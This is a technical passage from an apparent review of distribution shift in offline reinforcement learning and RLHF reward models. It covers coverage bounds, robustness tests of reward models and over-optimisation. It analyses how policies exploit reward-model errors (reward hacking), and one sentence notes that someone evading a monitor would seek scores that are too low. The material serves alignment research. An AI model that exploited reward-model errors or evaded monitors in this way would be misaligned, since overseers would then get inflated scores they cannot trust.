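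These gains suggest that strictly avoiding untried actions reduces performance. But the actions in these tasks are motor forces, where the distance between two actions is easy to measure and a small change usually has a small effect. Yao and colleagues describe learning the values of actions far from the data as an open problem. A first call-back may well be such an action, since there is no natural scale for measuring how far it is from the actions in the data.

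## Why a new action is a different problem from a new situation

The support desk's log contains no call-backs (a new action) and no queries about a new tax (a new situation). To judge a call-back or an answer to a tax query, a learned evaluator has to score a context-action pair that isn't in the log, and the two scores may be equally unreliable. Customers will ask about the tax whatever the evaluator's scores are, but a policy trained on those scores will offer call-backs only if they score well.

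### Which errors the policy seeks out

Suppose the evaluator's score is off by 0.2 whenever something is new, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. A hundred new kinds of query arrive, and the error is the same for every possible answer to a given query. The scores are too high for about half the queries and too low for the rest, so the errors roughly cancel on average. They also don't affect the desk's choices, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the order of the answers.

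Now suppose the query is familiar but there are ten new actions, all equally good, whose scores have independent errors of the same size. Because of the optimizer's curse, the action with the highest score is almost certainly overrated, and the policy's estimated value is then 0.2 too high. A new context doesn't cause the optimizer's curse if every action has the same error.

Errors on new contexts can still be biased in one direction. An evaluator fitted to easy queries will probably overrate every answer to a hard one, though training the policy for longer won't increase that error. The errors can also differ between answers. Suppose refunds and troubleshooting work equally well for queries about the new tax, and the evaluator's errors on them are independent. Picking the action with the higher score then overestimates the result by 0.1 on average, even though the desk has taken both actions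 thousands of times. Choosing the highest score therefore tends to favor overrated actions whenever the errors differ between the available actions. New actions make this worse because there can be so many of them, especially when actions are pieces of text.

### A prompt factor and a policy factor

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that separates the two kinds of novelty. They start from the reward model's root-mean-square error on the labelled data, $\varepsilon$, and ask how large its average error can be on the trained policy's responses. As in inverse propensity scoring, that average equals a weighted average of the errors on the labelled data, with weights

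$$w(x,y) = \frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)} \times \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts at deployment, $\rho_{\text{label}}$ is their distribution in the labelled data, $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_0$ is the policy that wrote the labelled responses. The average of a product can't exceed the product of the two root-mean-squares (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

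$$|\text{average error}| \le C\,\varepsilon, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[w^2\big]}.$$

The number $C$ is the coverage coefficient, and the average inside it runs over the labelled data. Tang and colleagues then show that $C \le C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{policy}}$, where

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\text{label}}}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}\Big)^2\Big]}, \qquad C_{\text{policy}} = \max_x \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]}.$$

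The table gives both factors for some simple cases, assuming that when one response becomes more likely, the others keep their relative proportions.

| Change between labelling and deployment | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Two prompt types go from 90/10 to 50/50 | $\sqrt{0.5^2/0.9 + 0.5^2/0.1}$ | 1.67 |
| A response goes from probability 0.01 to 0.5 | $\sqrt{0.5^2/0.01 + 0.5^2/0.99}$ | 5.0 |
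| A response goes from probability 0.0001 to 0.5 | $\sqrt{0.5^2/0.0001 + 0.5^2/0.9999}$ | 50 |
| A response goes from probability 0 to 0.5 | division by zero | infinite |

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the first two changes together limit the average error to $1.67 \times 5.0 \times 0.05 \approx 0.42$. Replacing 5.0 with 50 gives a bound of 4.2, which is useless because rewards in this theorem lie between 0 and 1. There is no finite bound for a response that starts at zero, and the theorem excludes that case by assumption.

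The error calculated from the policy factor can be close to the actual error. Suppose the reward model's only mistake is to overrate the response with probability 0.01 by 0.5. Its root-mean-square error on the labelled data is then 0.05, which looks small. A policy that gives this response half the time has an average error of 0.25, almost exactly $5.0 \times 0.05$. However, multiplying the two factors can give a larger coefficient than necessary, because the policy factor comes from the worst prompt. If the response becomes more likely only on the prompt type that made up 90% of the labelled data, the exact coefficient is 3.1, compared with 8.4 for the product. If it becomes more likely only on the other type, the exact coefficient is 8.0.

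The formula treats new actions and new contexts the same way. If the share of a prompt type or a response rises from 10% to 50%, its factor is 1.67, and a prompt type that nobody labelled makes the prompt factor infinite too. The bound limits only the size of the error, so it can't show that errors on new actions tend to be upward.

Training changes the policy factor but not the prompt factor. Developers who know what users will ask can label a matching sample of prompts before training. They can't label a matching sample of responses until the trained policy exists, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. London and Joachims found the same circularity between a reward predictor and the policy derived from it. Developers can still label new responses afterwards. If the response that started at 0.01 came to make up 10% of the labelled data, the policy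 factor would fall from 5.0 to 1.67 and the bound from 0.42 to 0.14, at least until further training changed the policy.

Developers can't directly compute the bound for a real system because, as Tang and colleagues note, $\varepsilon$ measures the distance from the true reward, which ranked pairs don't reveal.

### Formal support without useful coverage

A language model gives a nonzero probability to every response its generation rules permit, because softmax, the function that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), never returns exactly zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many correct responses are still so unlikely that they would almost never appear in practice. A response with probability 0.0001 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a thousand samples.

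An action can lack even formal support, meaning a nonzero probability of being chosen. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes ways of generating text that cut low probabilities to exactly zero. If developers collect responses for labelling with these methods, some strings can never enter the data.

To describe coverage more usefully, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask what share of the target policy's responses are at least $N$ times as likely under that policy as under the model that supplies the samples:

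$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

They ask whether about $N$ samples from a model will include a good response, but the same ratio also bears on whether annotators have seen the kind of response a policy now gives. Both policies have full formal support. For the response that rose from 0.0001 to 0.5, the ratio is 5,000, so half of the policy's output is at least a thousand times as likely as before. For the response that started at 0.01, the ratio is only 50, so none of the policy's output has become a thousand times as likely.

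Missing support can also be nearly harmless. If a policy takes an unsupported action one time in a thousand, the coefficient in Tang and colleagues' bound is infinite, but with rewards between 0 and 1, that action can add at most 0.001 to the average error. $\text{Cov}_N$ is also 0.001, however large $N$ is, so it gives a better idea of the risk.

Long responses cause a different problem because small changes in word probabilities multiply. Take a response made of 200 choices between a common word and a rare one. If training raises the probability of the common word from 0.9 to 0.95 at each choice, the policy factor is about 15, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.77. Yet a reader might hardly notice the difference, and it might hardly affect the scores of a reward model that responds mainly to content. A coefficient computed on exact strings can therefore exaggerate how new a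 policy's responses are. The evaluator needs good coverage of the features that affect its scores, much as marginalised IPS needs support for descriptions rather than individual actions.

How far a policy can move toward actions that are rare in its data depends partly on the reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports training models to produce a particular film quotation. With a pass-or-fail reward, a model that started with a 3.5% chance of producing it ended at 99.9%, while one that started at 0.5% reached only 10%. Models that never produced it in 10,000 samples before training still never did afterwards. With partial credit for strings close to the quotation, the model that had started at 0.5% reached nearly 50%. Similarly, success on a competition mathematics problem rose from 3.9% to 10.2% with a pass-or-fail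 reward, and to 92.2% with credit for correct intermediate steps.

Pass-or-fail rewards thus keep a policy close to what it could already do. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after training on automatically checked answers, allowing up to thousands of attempts per question. After training, one model solved 48 questions it had never solved before but failed 175 it had previously solved. A reward model, however, gives every response a graded score, so it probably acts more like the partial credit. It can lead a policy step by step towards responses that were once too rare to sample, but the policy will also follow any wrong scores along the way.

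### Unseen states in offline reinforcement learning

The review *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concludes that untried actions can corrupt training, while unseen states cause trouble only when someone uses the finished policy. This is because the Bellman backup uses untried actions but only logged states. The exception is training that uses a learned simulator of the environment. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* that such a simulator is never perfect, so a policy that behaves well in it can still end up in unfamiliar states in the real environment.

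Most research has concentrated on untried actions. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that unseen states now often matter more. They trained policies offline on six tasks, including mazes and a simulated robotic hand, then let the policies keep learning through interaction. Throughout, they compared each policy's actions with those of a near-optimal expert in three sets of states: states in the training log, states in a held-out part of the log, and states the policy itself visited.

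In many of the tasks, the extra learning improved the policy's actions only in the states the policy visited. Its accuracy on both sets of logged states stayed flat, which suggests that the policy had already learned about as much as it could there from offline training. Accuracy in the visited states was also the best predictor of performance. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the expert that produced the data. The noisier logs contained worse behaviour but covered more states, and policies trained on them generally did better.

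This is good evidence that new states matter, but it doesn't show that untried actions are a minor problem. The policies in the first test came from implicit Q-learning, which avoids the values of untried actions during training, so the test measured the problems that remained after a remedy for untried actions had been applied. The noise test can't separate the two either, because noise adds both new actions and the states they lead to. One of the paper's remedies also relies on extrapolating across actions, since it adjusts each action slightly in the direction that most increases the estimated value when the policy is in use. This improved performance on many of the eight tasks tested, so the value estimates must have been reasonably good some way beyond the logged actions.

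*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways for a policy to reach an unseen state: it takes an untried action, the environment varies by chance, or something outside disturbs it, such as wind pushing a robot. The paper's method, SCAS, trains the policy to return to familiar states. It adds noise to a logged state to create an unfamiliar one nearby, then trains the policy to choose an action that, according to a learned model of the environment, leads to the state that followed the original one in the log. Training gives more weight to next states with high estimated values, so that the policy doesn't return to familiar but bad states.

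On HalfCheetah, the running robot, the policy from SCAS stayed almost entirely within the logged states. The policies from conservative Q-learning and another standard method tended to enter unlogged states of extremely low value. The researchers also prove that applying the same rule to the logged states confines the policy to logged actions. But this remedy needs a sequence of choices, so a support desk that sends one reply per query cannot use it to steer an unfamiliar query back towards a familiar one.

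Remedies for untried actions can make new situations harder to handle. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) study a simulated robot arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around its target. They train it at four evenly spaced positions and test it at others. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change the task, so the right values are the same at every position. When the researchers made the values pessimistic in the same way at all four positions, performance at new positions stayed close to the best possible, even with errors ten times as large as the highest possible return. When the pessimism differed between positions, performance was never better than with uniform pessimism, and it fell as the pessimism increased.

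Real logs tend to make pessimism uneven. If the support desk had offered call-backs for queries about one tax but not about another, a pessimistic evaluator would lower its score for call-backs only on queries about the second. Its score for call-backs on a query about a third tax might then depend on which of the first two the query resembled. Weltevrede and colleagues chose the pessimistic values by hand for this test, so it isolates the effect but doesn't show how large it is with ordinary logs.

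### Where the distinction weakens

In a task with many steps, new actions create new contexts. A customer who has just received the desk's first call-back is in a state that the log doesn't contain, and she is there because the desk chose to call. If a policy takes an untried action at 2% of its steps, about 64% of runs with 50 steps will include at least one, and everything after the first one may be unfamiliar. The policy reached these later contexts because the actions leading there had high scores, so the evaluator's errors about them can also be biased upward.

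The same thing happens in conversations. The prompt for a chatbot's tenth reply includes its previous nine, so changing the policy also changes the prompts it receives. The prompt factor is then no longer fixed during training, and the clean separation in Tang and colleagues' bound holds only for the first reply.

Users can also search for the evaluator's errors. A customer who wants a refund might try ten wordings of the same complaint to find one that persuades the desk's system. If the evaluator's errors vary with the wording as they did with the ten new actions, the customer will almost always find a wording that makes the evaluator overrate a refund. Someone trying to get past a monitor would instead look for scores that are too low. Park and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee good behaviour in unseen states without further assumptions, because in the worst case an adversary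 chooses those states.

Whether a case involves a new action or a new situation depends partly on how researchers define the problem. Clay and colleagues describe text generation in two ways. If the action is the whole response, an unusual response is a new action. If the action is the next token and the state is all the text so far, the same response consists of familiar actions in unfamiliar states.

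The second description can make training seem to change the model much less than it does. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines the places in a text where a trained model's token probabilities differ most from the original model's. With one training method, only about 5% of the trained model's most likely tokens in those places had an original probability below 0.01, and with another almost none did. But a whole response can be effectively new even if none of its tokens was improbable under the original model. If the probabilities of ten tokens each rise from 0.1 to 0.9, the whole sequence becomes about 3.5 billion times as likely.

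The response became common because the policy was following the evaluator's scores, and redescribing the problem doesn't change that. So for any unfamiliar pair, asking whether someone or something searched for it using those scores is more useful than asking whether it counts as a new context or a new action. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish mismatches that arise because a policy has learned from those that arise because its environment has changed. They also compared three learning algorithms in a simple grid world, changing one part of the task at a time, and none did best under every change. A reward model that performs well on unfamiliar prompts may likewise fail on unfamiliar responses, so developers need to test it on each.

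## How reward models score unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

Researchers can test the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately by taking ranked pairs that a reward model already handles well and altering only the prompts or only the responses. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) reports the first direct test of this kind, using a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Each prompt was a text to summarise, and the two responses were summaries that people had ranked, all in English like the model's training data. The researchers machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, then counted how often the model still gave the higher score to the summary that people preferred.

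| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Before translation, the model's accuracy was 22.3 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. The pattern was the same in all three languages. Accuracy didn't recover when the prompt and summaries were in the same foreign language, so a mismatch between their languages doesn't explain the larger drop.

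The last column shows the calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The difference between two responses' scores implies a level of confidence. A lead of one point, for example, implies 73% confidence, and a well-calibrated model is right that often. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 87% on the original pairs and 86% on the translated summaries, so its confidence barely changed while its accuracy fell by almost seven points.

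LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random to vary the size of the change. A few changes to the summaries lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. Many changes lowered confidence too, and calibration ended up better than on the untouched summaries. But good calibration doesn't guarantee useful rankings, since a model that reports 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but can't rank anything. Slightly unfamiliar responses are more dangerous than very unfamiliar ones, because the model's confidence gives little warning that the score is wrong. Changes to the prompts mattered much less, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy by less than the researchers expected.

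These results come from one small model and one task. The researchers say that random word changes don't represent any real-world shift, and that after many changes the human ranking may no longer be correct. Translating the summaries can cause a similar problem. If people preferred a summary for its wording, a machine translation may remove the difference, and then even a perfect judge would disagree with the recorded ranking. Translating the prompt can't cause this problem because the summaries stay the same.

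Changes to prompts and changes to responses also have no common scale. A long post usually repeats its main points, so readers can still follow it after 15% of its words change, while a single wrong word can make a one-sentence summary false. The coverage coefficient doesn't provide a common scale either. If nobody labelled any French text, both the prompt factor and the policy factor in Tang and colleagues' bound are infinite.

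### Explicit and implied reward models

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on the ranked pairs themselves, and the trained model $\pi$ then implies a reward for every response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before this training, and $\beta$ is a fixed number. A response gets a high reward if training made it more probable. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared these implied rewards with those of ordinary, explicit reward models.

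For a prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same annotators. For a response shift, they kept the prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset but had a different language model, Llama 3, write new responses, which GPT-4 then ranked. The explicit reward model was more accurate under both shifts. But the comparison used only one model, with two billion parameters, and the prompt shift also changed the responses, since summaries of news articles differ from summaries of Reddit posts. The response shift may have been mild, because UltraFeedback already contains responses from many models.

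Most of the paper's results come from testing on different datasets, which changes the prompts, the responses and often the annotators together. On unfamiliar data, the implied reward model was less accurate than the explicit one by an average of 3 percentage points across all settings, and by at most 7. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data.

These mixed tests also show that a raw drop in accuracy can be misleading. An explicit model trained on UltraFeedback scored 77.7% on that dataset's own test pairs, 74.4% on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and 58.0% on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. A fairer baseline is a model trained on the dataset being tested, which scored 74.1% on Chatbot Arena and 70.4% on HH-RLHF. The shift to Chatbot Arena therefore did not reduce accuracy, and the whole three-point drop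 came from pairs that are harder to judge or have noisier labels. The shift to HH-RLHF reduced accuracy by about 12 points.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the gap between the two kinds of model. The researchers trained both kinds from six language models. Implied reward models usually did worse than explicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but as well or better when the task changed to mathematics or code. An explicit reward model scores a response from the language model's internal representation of it, which tends to be similar for two wordings of the same idea. An implied reward depends more on the exact words, so raising the reward of one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged, or even lower it. Two evaluators with the same log and the same starting model can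 therefore disagree about an unfamiliar response because they compute the score differently.

### Tests of many reward models

More recent studies cover many more reward models. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on pairs of chat responses, making five kinds of change to the prompts and five to the responses. They measured how much each change lowered a model's confidence in the better response. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant drop.

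| Change to the prompt | Models | Change to the responses | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks for emphasis | 2 | Longer, more detailed version | 4 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 | Headings and lists | 9 |
| Typing errors | 11 | Translation with headings and lists | 11 |
| Random username added | 12 | Synonyms | 20 |
| Random web link added | 13 | Translation | 22 |

Changes to the responses caused a significant fall in 66 of 130 cases, and changes to the prompts in 41. This agrees with LeVine and colleagues and extends their finding to much larger models. But Zang and colleagues changed the prompts and responses in different ways, and a stray web link is a smaller change than a full translation. Larger changes also didn't always affect more models. Translation alone affected 22 models, while translation combined with a longer, more structured layout affected only 11. The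 models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety questions.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models use the prompt at all. For each of 1,097 tasks, leading language models wrote four responses in different styles. Zhou and Li then wrote a prompt for each response that makes it the best of the four. One task asks for a definition of armed robbery. A terse, formal response suits a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one suits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

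A reward model that ignored the prompt would always favour the same response, so it would rank exactly half of the pairs correctly and pick the best of four a quarter of the time. The highest scores among 24 set-ups were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on the best of four. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 project scored 62.7% on pairs. The project's DPO model scored 55.4%, only 5.4 points above a model that ignores the prompt.

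Zhou and Li also paraphrased each prompt twice and left the responses unchanged, so this part of the benchmark tests only prompt changes. The reward model with the highest accuracy on pairs ranked the four responses the same way under all three wordings only 58% of the time. Some of the changes in ranking may be harmless swaps between two poor responses. The main accuracy figures don't separate the effect of unfamiliar prompts from that of unfamiliar responses. The responses may well be unlike those in the reward models' training data, but the benchmark has no matching set of familiar responses for comparison.

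### Harder problems and longer reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response, and developers use it mostly for mathematics and code. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that process reward models trained on school-level and moderately hard competition problems become less accurate on the hardest competition problems. In one set of experiments, models trained on easier problems still improved results on harder ones by 8–10% over taking the most common answer.

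The survey classes a move to harder problems as a shift in questions, but harder problems also lead to longer solutions with different steps. If the evaluator makes more mistakes, the cause could be the problem, the solution or both. To separate them, researchers could pair problems from the training set with solutions in an unfamiliar style, and new problems with solutions in a familiar style.

Unfamiliar responses matter more with reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write long traces in which they may try an approach and abandon it. An evaluator trained on short, tidy solutions might score the abandoned approach as a mistake even when the trace later corrects it. Liu and colleagues cite work in which using a reasoning model's own internal signals to select among its solutions improved final accuracy by at least 3.3% over using separate process reward models. This may be because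 evaluators do better on a familiar style of response, but the reasoning model may also just have been better at mathematics than the reward models.

Reward models that write out an assessment before giving a score are sometimes more accurate on unfamiliar tasks than those that output only a number. In one comparison in the survey, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.1% on questions from many academic subjects when models trained on other tasks wrote assessments first. But accuracy also rose from 91.0% to 93.4% on the kind of problem they had trained on, so better judgment in general may account for much of the gain.

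(The survey also says that LeVine and colleagues' 65.7% came from random word changes. It came from translation.)

### Errors that cancel

The way reward models learn offers one reason why new prompts do less damage. Suppose a model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x) + e(x,y),$$

where $r$ is the true score, $b(x)$ is an error shared by every response to the prompt, and $e(x,y)$ is an error specific to the response. Rankings depend only on differences between scores, so $b(x)$ cancels, like the support desk's shared errors on new kinds of query. Only a difference between $e(x,y)$ and $e(x,y')$ can change the order of two responses or the model's confidence in it.

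Errors on unfamiliar responses can also cancel, provided that both responses in the pair are unfamiliar in the same way. Suppose the prompt is familiar, but the reward model scores tables 1.5 too low because its training data contained none. If two responses are worth 2 and 1 and only the better one is a table, it gets 0.5 and loses to the other, which gets 1. If both are tables, they get 0.5 and −0.5, and the ranking is correct.

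LeVine and colleagues always translated both summaries, so a penalty on all French summaries would not have changed their results. The loss of 6.6 points must come from errors that differed between the two summaries. Their test may understate the problem because it never compares a familiar response with an unfamiliar one, where a penalty or bonus shared by all unfamiliar responses would also affect the result.

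In the paraphrase test in *RMGAP*, rewording a prompt often changed the order of the four responses. A change in $b(x)$ alone could not do this, so some of the errors caused by new prompts differ between responses and do not cancel.

Cancellation also fails when someone compares scores across prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used reward models to pick the top 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, a common way to select training data. People had rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selections of six reward models averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting from each score the model's average score on the other responses to the same prompt left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33.

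The part of the score shared by all responses to a prompt therefore carried useful information about which prompts had good responses. This was true even for the three reward models trained on ranked pairs, although that training does nothing to make scores comparable between prompts. On a new kind of prompt, the shared part could be badly wrong, and a test of rankings would not detect the error. An operator who accepts every response above a fixed score could then accept bad responses or reject good ones.

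### Reward models that barely use the prompt

Another explanation is that many reward models' scores depend little on the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had reward models score solutions to mathematics problems without the questions. Removing the question changed the scores less than removing half of the solution did, and the ranking of the solutions stayed fairly stable.

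In one test, a language model wrote 16 solutions per problem and a reward model chose the best. Average accuracy over four sets of problems was 64.4% without any selection, 66.5% when the reward model was given both the question and the solutions, and 66.1% when it was given only the solutions. The reward model therefore kept about four-fifths of its benefit without the question. This is possible partly because a solution often restates the problem, and because some mistakes, such as faulty arithmetic, can be detected without the question.

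Changing the numbers in the question moved the scores much more than deleting the question did. The reward model evidently compares the solution with the question to some extent. The changed numbers contradict the solution, whereas deleting the question leaves nothing to compare it with.

LeVine and colleagues' small drop in accuracy with translated prompts is what we would expect if scoring errors cancel or if the reward model makes little use of the prompt. The second explanation also accounts for why random prompts did so little harm. Rankings on new prompts are sound if the errors cancel, but if the model makes little use of the prompt, they are sound only when the same response would be better under most prompts, as when the other response is a badly written summary or a solution with an arithmetic error. When the prompt determines which response is better, as in *RMGAP*, even the best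 reward models rank three pairs in ten wrongly. A small drop in accuracy on new prompts is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can judge which response suits them.

### A preference for probable text

Errors on unfamiliar responses would be easier to anticipate if they had a consistent direction. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, found a possible one. They trained reward models on one kind of data and tested them on another, in 69 combinations. They also scored the same test pairs with a simple rule that involves no preference training: choose the response with the lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a response of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is

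$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\Big).$$

The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 10 if every token has a probability of one tenth.

The largest reward model, with about 30 billion parameters, matched this rule's choice on 70% of the test pairs but the correct answer on only 66%. It also tended to do worst on the datasets where the rule did worst. If reward models favour probable text, they will tend to underrate good but unusual responses, such as a correct proof by a rarely used method, and overrate fluent responses that repeat a common misconception.

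Clymer and colleagues doubted that reward models had learned a rule of preferring the more probable response. The models could have picked up such a rule from their training pairs, where the more probable response was usually the better one. If so, models trained on data where the rule worked best should have followed it most closely, but the correlation between how well the rule worked and how closely models followed it was only 0.2. The researchers suggest instead, on evidence they call weak, that reward models rely on features common in ordinary text, such as an agreeable tone, and that these features happen to make a response more probable.

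A response with a low probability doesn't always get a low score. Razin and colleagues trained an implied reward model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, it ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, although it never wrote a correct route itself. This is possible because the implied reward measures how much training raised a response's probability, not the probability itself. With $\beta = 1$, a response that goes from one in a billion to about seven in a billion gains two points. But the model had trained on correct routes through other networks, so this result doesn't show that it would recognise a good response of a kind it had never seen.

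### Familiar text without preference labels

A reward model usually starts from a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, so a response can be familiar to it even if no annotator has judged anything similar. Clymer and colleagues trained their largest model to judge answers to Python programming tasks, and it then judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. In a test by LeVine and colleagues, translation was about as harmful as changing 15% of the words. They suspect that pretraining on several languages also reduced the effect of translation, but they didn't test this explanation.

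For explicit reward models, a short calculation shows how pretraining can help. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. If $h$ and $h'$ are the representations of two responses and $u$ is the list of weights, then

$$|\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y')| \le \lVert u \rVert \, \lVert h - h' \rVert.$$

Responses with similar representations must therefore get similar scores. The support desk lacked this smoothness across actions, but a reward model has it because pretraining provides a way to measure the distance between a new response and the ones that annotators judged. The inequality only limits how much the model's scores can differ, though. Responses with similar representations can still differ in quality, since pretraining teaches a model to predict text rather than judge it.

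Clymer and colleagues found cases where a reward model misjudged a response even though pretraining had made that kind of response familiar. They trained a model on ordinary instructions and responses, then tested it on instructions that forbid something but mention a reward for doing it anyway. In a simplified example, the prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks and says not to answer in capital letters, even though using capitals would earn the responder $100. The model tended to score the disobedient response higher. It had seen many people who want $100 in ordinary text during pretraining, but it had not learned from its training pairs that the response was wrong.

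## Training a policy against a reward model built on older responses

A reward model makes more mistakes on responses unlike those it was trained on, and training a language model against it tends to produce such responses. The reward model usually learns from ranked responses written by earlier models. As the language model learns to write responses that score highly, its output drifts away from those earlier responses, while the reward model usually stays the same.

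To slow the drift, developers charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy, where training started. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big].$$

The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero when the two policies are identical, its unit is the nat, and $\beta$ is the price of each nat. The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

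$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that a small average error on the reference policy's responses doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the policy's probabilities depend exponentially on the learned score. With $\beta = 0.02$, overrating one response by 0.1 multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored response by $e^5$, or about 148.

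*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a model that writes one of three responses, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned score is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. If that feature is a confident tone that only the rare response has, the learned scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response gets the highest score. In tests on pairs of different responses, the reward model would still choose the better one 92% of the time, because few pairs include the rare response.

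| Policy | Share of the rare response | Average learned score | Average true quality | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| $\beta = 0.03$ | 53% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.1 |

Light training helps because the policy mostly replaces the mediocre response with the good one. With a weaker penalty, the policy comes to give mostly the rare response, and true quality falls below its starting level even though the learned score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation.

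### Measuring over-optimisation

Later work builds on the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human judgments at every stage of training was too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It ranked 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

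They did this by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL, they found that the gold score followed

$$d\,(a - b\,d) \ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad d\,(a - b \ln d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level at $d = a/b$, which is four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the same fall takes about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

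Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one.

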